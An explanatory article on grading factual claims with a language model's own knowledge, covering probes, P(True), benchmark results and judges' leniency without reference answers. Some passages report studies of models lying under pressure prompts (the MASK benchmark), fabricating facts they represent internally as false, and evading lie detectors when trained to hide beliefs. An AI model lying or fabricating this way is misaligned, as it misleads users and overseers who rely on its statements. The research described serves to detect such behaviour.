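# Can a Model's Own Knowledge Serve as the Standard for Grading Factual Claims?

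## What is grading by the model's own knowledge?

In closed-book grading, also called reference-free factuality scoring, a language model judges whether a factual claim is true without a reference answer or documents to consult. Its verdict therefore depends on what it learned during training. Developers use these verdicts to estimate how often a model's answers are wrong, and some also use them in training, rewarding a model for claims that it or another model accepts. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, treat closed-book grading as a task in its own right.

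The claim "No mammal lays eggs" is false, because platypuses and echidnas are mammals and lay eggs, but it is nearly true, so many readers would accept it. One way to grade it is to compare it with a reference answer that someone wrote in advance. If the reference answer lists the platypus and the echidnas as egg-laying mammals, the claim contradicts it and fails. Another way is a retrieval-grounded check, in which a program searches for documents on mammals and eggs, finds an encyclopedia article on the platypus, and compares the claim with the article. The claim fails this check too.

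The closed-book way is to ask a model whether the claim is true and to accept the reply. Here the outcome depends on the model, and sometimes on the wording. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, put almost this question to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. To "Do mammals lay eggs?" it answered no. To the same question about platypuses it answered yes, and it also answered that platypuses are mammals. A grader that relied on the first reply would pass the false claim, and a grader that happened to ask about platypuses would fail it. (In fairness to Llama, "Do mammals lay eggs?" sounds like a question about mammals in general, and in general they do not.)

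The judge is the model that gives the verdict, and the policy is the model whose claims it grades. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning for the system that training adjusts. One model can be both the judge and the policy. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of models as judges, defines the general case as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the judge J takes n candidates and returns a result R, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. In closed-book grading of a single claim, n is 1 and R is a score or a yes or no.

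A long answer usually mixes true statements with false ones, so most pipelines first split it into atomic claims, single statements that can each be true or false on their own. The splitting matters more than it may seem. "It lays eggs" has no truth value until someone fixes what "it" refers to, and Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a filtering model over their test data to remove claims with that defect. For each claim that remains, the judge produces a truth score, a number s between 0 and 1 that estimates how probable it is that the claim is true:

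s ≈ P(Verified | y)

Here y is only the text of the claim. The score cannot depend on the question that prompted the claim, the rest of the answer, or any outside evidence. For "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", a good judge might return 0.98. The judge can do better than chance only by drawing on its parametric knowledge, the information that a model holds in its weights and can use without looking anything up.

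### Why grade without looking anything up

Unlike quiz questions, most of what people ask a model to write, such as a short biography of a minor official or an account of how a drug works, has no answer key. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE scored a text by the words it shared with a reference text, and Li and colleagues describe how badly that works for open-ended answers.

Search removes the need for an answer key, but it takes time. Vazhentsev and colleagues estimate that retrieval takes between hundreds of milliseconds and several seconds per claim. That is tolerable for one answer, but a training run that samples 100,000 answers with 20 claims in each needs two million verdicts. At one second per claim, the searches would take 23 days on a single machine running them one after another. Parallel machines shorten the wait but don't reduce the total work. A badly phrased query,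 a gap in the index or an outdated page can also lead a search-based grader to reject a true claim or accept a false one. The closed-book method that the same researchers propose needed about a twentieth of the computing time of their search-based baseline, but the baseline was more accurate on two of the three small models they tried.

Specialists in scientific claims have doubts about whether a model's weights hold enough knowledge to do without search. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4, released in 2023, gave promising results on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. But performance without retrieval fell substantially on a more open version of that test and on claims about COVID. The paper's own system searches the web only when the model is uncertain.

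### Knowledge or belief

"The model's own knowledge" can mean at least three things, which can differ within a single model. It can mean the model's stated answer, as with Llama and the platypus. It can mean the probability the model assigns to a statement. Because a model assigns fairly high probability to almost any grammatical sentence, Fierro and colleagues define belief as high confidence in a proposition relative to the alternatives, such as Berlin rather than Hamburg as the capital of Germany. Finally, it can mean what researchers can read from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

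A model's activations sometimes conflict with its output. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a search through transcripts in which a tool translated the model's activations into short English descriptions. A recurring finding was that when the model invented facts, its activations represented the content as a fabrication. The transcripts came mostly from an early snapshot of the model, and monitoring systems had already flagged them as concerning, so the finding does not show how often this happens in ordinary use. It shows that a false statement need not reflect a false belief, and that a judge with access to activations could in principle catch errors that are not apparent from the model's output.

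A survey by Fierro and colleagues bears on whether philosophers would call any of this knowledge. They took five accounts of knowledge from epistemology, translated each into a condition on language models, and asked 105 people how far they agreed with each. About half of the respondents were philosophers and a third were computer scientists.

| Account of knowledge | What it asks of a model | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
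|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | The claim is true and the model believes it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | As above, with a rationale for the belief | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | The claim is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue | The claim is true, and the model believes it only out of an aim at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
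| Predictive success | The claim is probably true and believed, and so are the relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

Four of the five accounts build in truth. The exception, under which a model could count as knowing whatever it asserts, is the one that both groups rejected most firmly. (It derives from Timothy Williamson, whose own theory also makes knowledge entail truth, so the translation is a loose one.)

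Whether a model counts as knowing a particular fact can depend on the account of knowledge used. On a strict version of the true-belief account, a model believes a proposition only if it also believes what follows from it and believes nothing that contradicts it. Llama-3 fails this test for "Platypuses are mammals" because it also says that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. It passes on the justified-belief account because it could explain step by step why a platypus is a mammal.

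When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. When asked whether such models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The sample was small and the respondents had 2024 models in mind, so the percentages may well have changed since. Regardless of these results, if knowledge requires truth, then a judge that knows whether a claim is true grades it correctly by definition, and the open question is whether it knows. A closed-book grader can draw only on the judge's beliefs, and the established term "parametric knowledge" covers both the true and the false ones.

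### Honesty and accuracy

A model's beliefs are the right standard for grading its honesty, because honesty depends on whether the model asserts what it believes. Accuracy depends on whether those beliefs match the facts. A model that believes no mammal lays eggs, and says so, is being honest even though its claim is false.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) measures separately whether a model lies and whether its beliefs are accurate. It contains 1,500 examples, 500 of them withheld from publication. Each uses a proposition with a known answer, T, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" makes a false statement convenient, for instance by asking the model to draft a press release for a client whom the true figure would embarrass. The testers also ask about the proposition in neutral terms three times, and add two related questions if it is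 a yes-or-no proposition. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, B. Otherwise, the test treats the model as having no belief about the proposition. A judge model identifies the answer given under pressure, S, and a program compares the values. The model's statement counts as a lie if S ≠ B, and its belief counts as inaccurate if B ≠ T.

The judge in this design only extracts what a reply asserts and does not use its own knowledge of the poverty rate. Even this limited task produces some errors. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

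Among the models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The honesty trend no longer describes frontier models well. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the held-back examples, the top score is now about 96%, against 60% for GPT-4o. That score is the share of cases without a lie, so it includes evasive replies and cases where no belief was identified, which together make up roughly 25 to 35% of replies. People also disagree about what should count as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected grading that excuses obvious role-play, and reports dishonesty of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 and 0.67% for Grok 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the older ones.

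The gap between the two properties remains despite these gains. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 95.4% for honesty on MASK and 70.2% correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate on a closed-book test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also had a 6% higher rate of false answers. Both rates can rise together because the newer model declines fewer questions.

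MASK measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, so that comparison needs no outside source. Closed-book grading uses a belief where MASK uses the ground truth, T. When the judge and policy are the same model, the grade checks whether the model stands by its claim when asked in neutral terms. This can expose a fabrication that the model does not believe, but a sincere error will usually pass because the model grades the claim using the same belief that produced it. A different model as judge may hold different beliefs, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

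### Measuring a judge

Researchers test a judge on claims whose truth they have established by other means. Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, can be very misleading in these tests. If 90 out of 100 claims are true, a judge that passes every claim scores 90% without catching any of the 10 false ones.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of true claims that the judge passes and the share of false claims that it rejects. The same judge, which passes every claim, scores 50%. When "true" is the positive verdict, the false-positive rate is the share of false claims that the judge passes, which is 100% here. Some papers, including one by Vazhentsev and colleagues, treat "false" as the positive verdict, so their false-positive rate is the share of true claims that the judge wrongly flags.

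ROC-AUC evaluates truth scores without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Across the nine datasets in the same study, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.84, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.75 when asked for a verdict in words. A high ROC-AUC does not make the scores usable as probabilities. For example, a judge that gave every true claim 0.99 and every false claim 0.90 would rank them perfectly, but a cut-off of 0.5 would pass every claim, including the false ones.

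Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, measures how much more two graders agree than they would by chance, given how often each passes claims: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two graders that each pass 90% of claims would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5.

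## How is a truth score drawn from a model without references?

A grader can compute a truth score from a model's stated answer, from the probabilities the model assigns to words, or from its activations. Some methods also need a set of claims that people or programs have already labelled true or false. A method trained on such labels relies on an outside standard, even if it looks nothing up while grading.

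### Asking for a verdict

The simplest method is to prompt the model to judge the claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues told the model to act as an expert fact-checker, gave it ten worked examples, and asked for an explanation of one or two sentences followed by TRUE or FALSE. They also told it that a small error in a date or number makes the whole claim false. Other researchers ask the model for a number, such as a probability between 0 and 1, but Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried several numerical scales on small open models and got poor results with all of them.

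A written verdict needs only the model's text output, so it works on closed commercial models. It also needs no training set, though the ten examples are a few labelled claims. Its weakness is that a model's report of its beliefs is just more text. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a model asked about its beliefs probably does not inspect its internal state. It only has to give a reply that is reasonable by the standards of its training.

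### The probability of "True"

A model that writes TRUE may have given that word a probability of 0.51 or 0.99, and the written verdict doesn't show which. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from Anthropic, uses the probability itself as the score. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The grader runs the model once on this prompt and takes the probability that the model assigns to option (A) as the next token (a token is a word or word fragment, the unit in which models process text). This probability is called P(True).

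The largest of their models had 52 billion parameters. On answers from multiple-choice tests, its P(True) was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. About 70% of the answers it scored at 0.7, for example, were right. P(True) did worse on the model's own answers. Without worked examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, and a smaller model's answers were easier for models of every size to sort into right and wrong. Twenty worked examples improved the calibration much more than the ranking. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. Models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated at first, but softening all their probabilities by the same factor mostly fixed this.

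### The probability of the claim itself

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and therefore to any sentence y of n tokens:

P(y) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Sequence probability scores a sentence y by P(y), the product of its token probabilities, on the assumption that a model assigns lower probability to false statements than to true ones. Long sentences get a low score whatever they assert. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.001, and twenty give about 0.000001. Perplexity corrects for length by computing P(y)^(−1/n), where n is the number of tokens. It is 2 in both cases, and lower values indicate more likely sentences. Both methods need a single pass through the model and no labels.

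A model can assign a lower probability to an oddly worded truth, or a truth about an obscure person, than to a familiar falsehood. A refinement called claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove the uncertainty that comes from wording and choice of topic. In tests by Vazhentsev and colleagues, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.698 on Llama 3.1 8B, slightly below plain sequence probability, and did no better than guessing on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. It also took almost twenty times as long.

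### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling methods need the question as well as the claim. SelfCheckGPT (2023) asks a model the same question several times and scores a statement by how well the other replies support it. Semantic entropy groups the replies by meaning and computes H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the share of replies in group c. If ten replies all agree, H is 0, and if they split seven to three, it is 0.61. Neither method needs labels, though whether agreement is evidence of truth is a separate question. Vazhentsev and colleagues left sampling methods out of their comparison because the graders in it see only the claim.

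### Classifiers on the model's activations

A model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole sentence. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

SAPLMA, which Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a probe on labelled statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" (false). Levinstein and Herrmann describe the original probe as a small neural network and the data as 6,084 statements on six subjects. Azaria and Mitchell always tested a probe on a subject missing from its training data, to see whether it had learned something more general than facts about animals or cities.

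Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022, trains a probe without labels. It uses pairs of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and adjusts the probe p to make this quantity small on average:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, and the second is small when the probe makes a confident choice between the two statements. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is, so they can't be used as probabilities. The loss also doesn't depend on which statement is true. If the two probabilities sum to 1, reversing the probe's scale leaves the loss unchanged, so deciding which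 end means "true" requires outside information.

INTRA, the method that Vazhentsev and colleagues propose, needs labels and draws on many layers at once. The grader gives the model the instruction "Generate true statement", inserts the claim as the model's reply, and records the hidden state hₗ(yᵢ) of each token i at each layer l. It then combines the tokens of each layer into a single vector:

αₗ,ᵢ = exp(θ·hₗ(yᵢ)) / Σₖ exp(θ·hₗ(yₖ))

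hₗ(y) = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ hₗ(yᵢ)

Training sets the vector θ, which determines how much weight α each token gets. The weights in a layer sum to 1. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", for example, "Paris" could count for more than "is". A linear classifier with learned weights W turns each layer's vector into a probability, where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) keeps the result between 0 and 1:

pₗ(Verified | y) = σ(W·hₗ(y))

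Finally, a regression combines the layers in the middle third of the model, the set L:

INTRA(y) = Σ βₗ q(pₗ(Verified | y)) + b, summed over the layers l in L

The function q puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale. θ and W are fitted on one part of the training data, and the layer weights βₗ and the constant b on a separate part. The sum in the last formula can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so INTRA ranks claims but does not by itself give a probability. The choice of layers makes a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, layers 11 to 22 gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.777, compared with 0.744 for layer 16 alone, 0.653 for the first group of layers and 0.680 for the last.

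### How the methods compare

In March 2026, Vazhentsev and colleagues ran 18 methods on three small open models, using 52,668 claims from nine datasets. The claims include trivia about obscure people, sentences about cities built from templates, statements from long model-written answers, claims that human fact-checkers had investigated, and claims in 25 languages. For some of the methods, the table gives ROC-AUC averaged over the nine datasets and time per claim on Ministral.

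| Method | Labels needed | Time | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Phi-4-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | None | 30 ms | 0.709 | 0.690 | 0.664 | 0.688 |
| Perplexity | None | 30 ms | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.666 | 0.675 |
| Written verdict | Ten examples | 250 ms | 0.747 | 0.722 | 0.691 | 0.720 |
| SAPLMA | Training set | 31 ms | 0.702 | 0.684 | 0.654 | 0.680 |
| CCS, adapted to use labels | Training set | – | 0.711 | 0.530 | 0.731 | 0.657 |
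| INTRA | Training set | 56 ms | 0.777 | 0.728 | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| Written verdict with search | Ten examples | 950 ms | 0.777 | 0.782 | 0.765 | 0.775 |

GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, averaged 0.84 without search. The gap between it and the small models is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table, so the choice of judge matters more than the choice of method. The comparison includes no larger model from 2026, and outsiders cannot run INTRA on a closed model because they cannot access its hidden states.

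INTRA's lead over the written verdict is small, and part of it comes from a test set that resembles its training data. INTRA was trained on claims from PopQA, a collection of trivia questions, and a separate portion of PopQA is one of the nine test sets. On that portion, INTRA scored 0.893 on Llama, above GPT-4.1's 0.847. Over the other eight datasets, its average on Llama is 0.762, compared with 0.749 for the written verdict and 0.783 for the verdict with search. On Ministral, INTRA's 0.711 is below the written verdict's 0.730. Training on labelled claims clearly helps with similar claims, but its benefit on other claims is doubtful.

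When asked for a written verdict on claims in languages other than English, the models refused or gave a similar non-answer in up to 58% of cases. On the multilingual dataset, Llama's written verdicts scored 0.519, barely above chance.

The truth labels in these tests are also imperfect. The largest dataset contains 36,427 claims that Llama 3.1 8B generated and the larger Llama 3.1 70B checked against supplied evidence. A method's score on that dataset therefore measures its agreement with the 70B model's judgments, including any mistaken ones.

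### Knowledge that a model does not express

Scores from activations would be especially valuable if models held facts that never reach their answers. Gekhman and colleagues tested for this with a definition of knowledge based on ranking. For a question q, take every pair of a correct answer a and a plausible incorrect answer ã. The model's knowledge, relative to a scoring method S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

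K(q; S) = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of pairs)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal states gives a higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer if it was missing, and used a judge model to grade each answer against the reference. They computed the internal score with a linear probe trained on separate questions with labelled answers.

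One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The probability of the answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

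On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best output-based score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For about 7% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had almost no chance of generating it. P(True) was the best output-based score in every test, so even a grader without access to activations can often get a model to recognise an answer it would not give. This favours closed-book grading, where the claim already contains the answer.

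How much knowledge counts as hidden depends on which prompts researchers have tried. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but the study compared it with three, using one wording of each question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the right context can often bring such facts out. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of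 them. With reasoning, they failed to recall 11 or 12%.

In the same study, most models did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did when they could pick it from a list. Picking from a list is easier than judging a single claim, however, because the model only has to find the best option. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply, and the model chose the new option too rarely.

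A probe might also succeed by detecting that a question is easy for models in general. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tested this by predicting whether a model would answer correctly, once from the model's own hidden states and once from another model's. Overall, the two predictions did about equally well. On factual questions that only one of the two models got right, the model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, which is evidence that they contain a little information the other model lacks.

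### Do probes track truth?

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt SAPLMA and CCS on LLaMA 30B, a Meta model from 2023. Their SAPLMA-style probes, trained on other subjects, classified 81 to 83% of scientific statements correctly. On negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53 and 60%. The CCS probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was 50 to 57% because most had learned which sentence of each pair contained a negation.

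The two philosophers also argue that better data would not solve the problem. People can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed and easy to verify online. A probe that tracked being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to verify, would pass the same tests. CCS uses no labels, but it cannot tell such a property from truth either, because the probability that a statement has the property and the probability that it doesn't also sum to 1.

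Even an accurate probe might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to a forecaster who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle does not believe them, since he acts on the opposite view.

Later researchers replied that probes can find truth in a model's hidden states if they are applied in the right place. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark probed hidden states that influence a model's output and found directions (weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state) that separated true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures. Bürger and colleagues attributed the failure on negations to two directions, one that tracks truth in every sentence and one that reverses when the sentence contains a "not". In *Testing the Limits of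 Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated such tests at every layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" ranked negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, with false ones above true ones, but in the middle layers it ranked them well.

The choice of layer is therefore a plausible cause of some failures, but it does not fully explain the results of Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes failed on the late layers of their model, from the 52nd to the 60th. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, and that an instruction to assess correctness changed which direction the probe found. They cite the results of *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which tested probes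 and P(True) on reworded statements, as further evidence that probes are more fragile than earlier work assumed.

Tests on larger models have not settled the dispute. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth but missed lies told to please the user. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 31 open models with up to a trillion parameters. When a prompt told the model to lie, the detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on models trained to hide a belief, and Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A failed probe still does not prove that the information is missing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case in which the training data did not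 distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribed, so the probe failed although a linear classifier could still have recovered the truth.

The most telling cases for grading are those where the model is wrong about a claim. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that when a false answer comes from a strong association learned in training, the hidden states look much like those of correct recall. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied cases where the truth and the model's opinion conflict. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered questions about mathematics and films, then said whether they believed their own answers. Lu compared correct answers that a model rejected with wrong answers that it endorsed, such as 197 for 14 × 14.

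A probe that tracks truth should score correct answers the model rejects above wrong answers it endorses. Lu trained simple linear probes on one subject, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other. In all eight tests, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, and a randomly chosen wrong answer outranked a randomly chosen correct one with a probability between 0.57 and 0.87. Although the training labels came from outside the model, the scores mostly followed the model's opinion when the two conflicted. Lu deliberately selected cases where the model was confidently wrong, so the figures do not measure how common such cases are in ordinary use. More complex probes might also do better.

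## On which claims are these scores right, and on which do they fail?

If a truth score mostly reflects the judge's opinion, it is accurate when that opinion is correct. In practice, a judge with nothing to consult grades fairly well on questions it could have answered itself, and often little better than chance on the rest. The most direct evidence is in *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). The figures here are from its revised version of April 2026.

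Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with full reference answers for the study, spending about an hour on each. One question is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's 2023 accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test with reference answers by GPT-4. They found that 15 of those 40 references were wrong or badly reasoned, and rewrote them. Six models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answered all 200 questions. Human graders gave each of the 1,200 answers three separate marks, and were told to fail any answer with an error in it. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

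Five of the models then served as judges under three conditions: with no reference, with the judge's own answer as the reference, and with the human-written answer as the reference. People had also graded the judges' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it got wrong. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human graders as kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

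| Judge | No reference, all questions | No reference, judge had answered correctly | No reference, judge had answered wrongly | Human reference, judge had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

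GPT-4o's kappa of 0.16 has a margin of error of 0.14, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. Kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so comparisons between the two groups of questions are a little rough. The rise from 0.16 to 0.81 doesn't have this problem, because both values are for the same answers, graded without and with a human reference.

Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference did not help on the questions it had got wrong, where its agreement with the graders was 0.13. In a second task, the judge had to pick the correct one of two answers. Using its own answer as the reference raised agreement from 0.78 to 0.86 when that answer was right and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 when it was wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, using its answers as references worked nearly as well for the five judges (0.61) as using human-written ones (0.69). Agreement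 was 0.21 with deliberately wrong references and 0.46 with no reference. With human-written references, even the small Qwen model agreed with the graders more closely (0.63) than GPT-4o did without them.

Many of these questions require arithmetic as well as knowledge, and the judges are models from 2024. A newer study, *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), reports a similar result for small open models, based on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. With the answer key, Qwen3-14B reached a kappa of 0.67 and accepted 10% of the wrong answers. Without the key, neither Qwen3-14B nor an 8-billion-parameter model could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Removing the key mattered far more than which of the two models did the judging.

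### How an average hides the failure

GPT-4o's agreement over all questions, 0.47, is higher than its agreement on either group. Pooling groups with different rates of correct answers can produce this result without any error in the table. Suppose that 90% of answers to easy questions are correct and 20% of answers to hard ones are, and that a judge passes the same percentage of each group, chosen at random. Its kappa within each group is 0. If half of all answers are to easy questions, the judge agrees with the experts on 75% of answers, compared with the 50.5% expected by chance from the overall pass rate of 55%. Its pooled kappa is therefore 0.49, only because it passes a larger share of answers to easy questions than to hard ones.

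*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding result for ROC-AUC: a judge that responds only to the difficulty of a question can score above 0.5. The paper cancels out difficulty by comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same question. A test set of atomic claims on many subjects may have the same flaw. If most of its claims about capital cities are true and most of its claims about minor footballers are false, a judge can rank them well by subject alone. Such a score doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular claim about a footballer is true.

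### A lean towards "correct"

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that without a reference answer, they erred mostly by accepting wrong answers. Adding the reference answer to the prompt reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme setting. In the sample Kranti and Vajjala checked, the reversals generally agreed with human judgments.

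*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same lean in 11 judges from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects, every judge passed more answers than were correct. The excess ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 22 for Mistral Large 2. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern in ratings of general quality. The scores of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale, which the paper attributes to most responses seeming strong when rated one at a time. Something like this probably happens with facts too, because a judge without the relevant knowledge can still detect whether a claim is fluent and the right kind of answer, and a language model's false claims are usually both.

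Giving the judge either evidence or a reference answer removes much of the problem. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured a judge's balanced accuracy on 500 pairs from a question-answering test at 0.645 with neither, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference answer. The last figure somewhat overstates the judge's accuracy, because a correct answer in this test repeats the reference and is therefore easy to mark correct. The study also found that a reference can make grading worse when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, as with summaries. Judges also do not always follow the reference. Lee (2026) found that scores became unreliable when the reference conflicted with the judge's own knowledge.

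### Does a good answerer make a good judge?

Lin and colleagues also tested whether models judge answers better on the questions they can answer themselves. As a judge, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on the MMLU-Pro questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the others. (F1 combines the share of passed answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge passes.) This gap may overstate the link between answering and judging, because the questions a strong judge gets right are mostly ones that other models get right too, so even a judge that says "correct" too readily does well on them.

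To allow for this, the researchers recorded three things for each question. G is 1 if the judge's own answer was right, J is 1 if its verdict was right, and A is 1 if the answer under judgment was right. From the ordinary correlations r between each two of these, they computed a partial correlation:

r(G, J | A) = (r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)) / √((1 − r(G, A)²) × (1 − r(J, A)²))

The numerator removes the part of the link between G and J that A accounts for, and the denominator rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. For 11 judges on three tests, 25 of the 33 values were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, the values ranged from 0.13 to 0.29. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is largely independent of the ability to answer.

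The numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. A judge that graded purely by comparing each answer with its own would not reach 1 either, because a judge with a wrong answer is still right to reject a different wrong answer. The researchers ran nearly this experiment when they gave each judge its own answer as a reference, and the MMLU-Pro values rose only to between 0.41 and 0.59. Compared with that range, the original values are low but not negligible. Part of the shortfall comes from judges accepting wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves. On such answers in MMLU-Pro, even Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60%.

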